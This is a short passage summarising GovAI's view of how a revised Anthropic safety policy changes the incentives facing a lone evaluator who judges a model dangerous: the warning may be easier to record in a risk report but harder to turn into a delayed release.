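GovAI explains that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring a model over a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that the model was below it. A lone evaluator who disagreed was asking her colleagues to accept those consequences. Under the new policy, they can agree with her by describing the danger in a risk report, which is less of a burden. GovAI thought it better for the company to be honest about the limits of what it would do than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow, but worried that a report of an unacceptable risk would provoke less reaction than a pause. The new policy may make it easier for the evaluator to get her warning into the report but harder to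 get the release delayed because of it.
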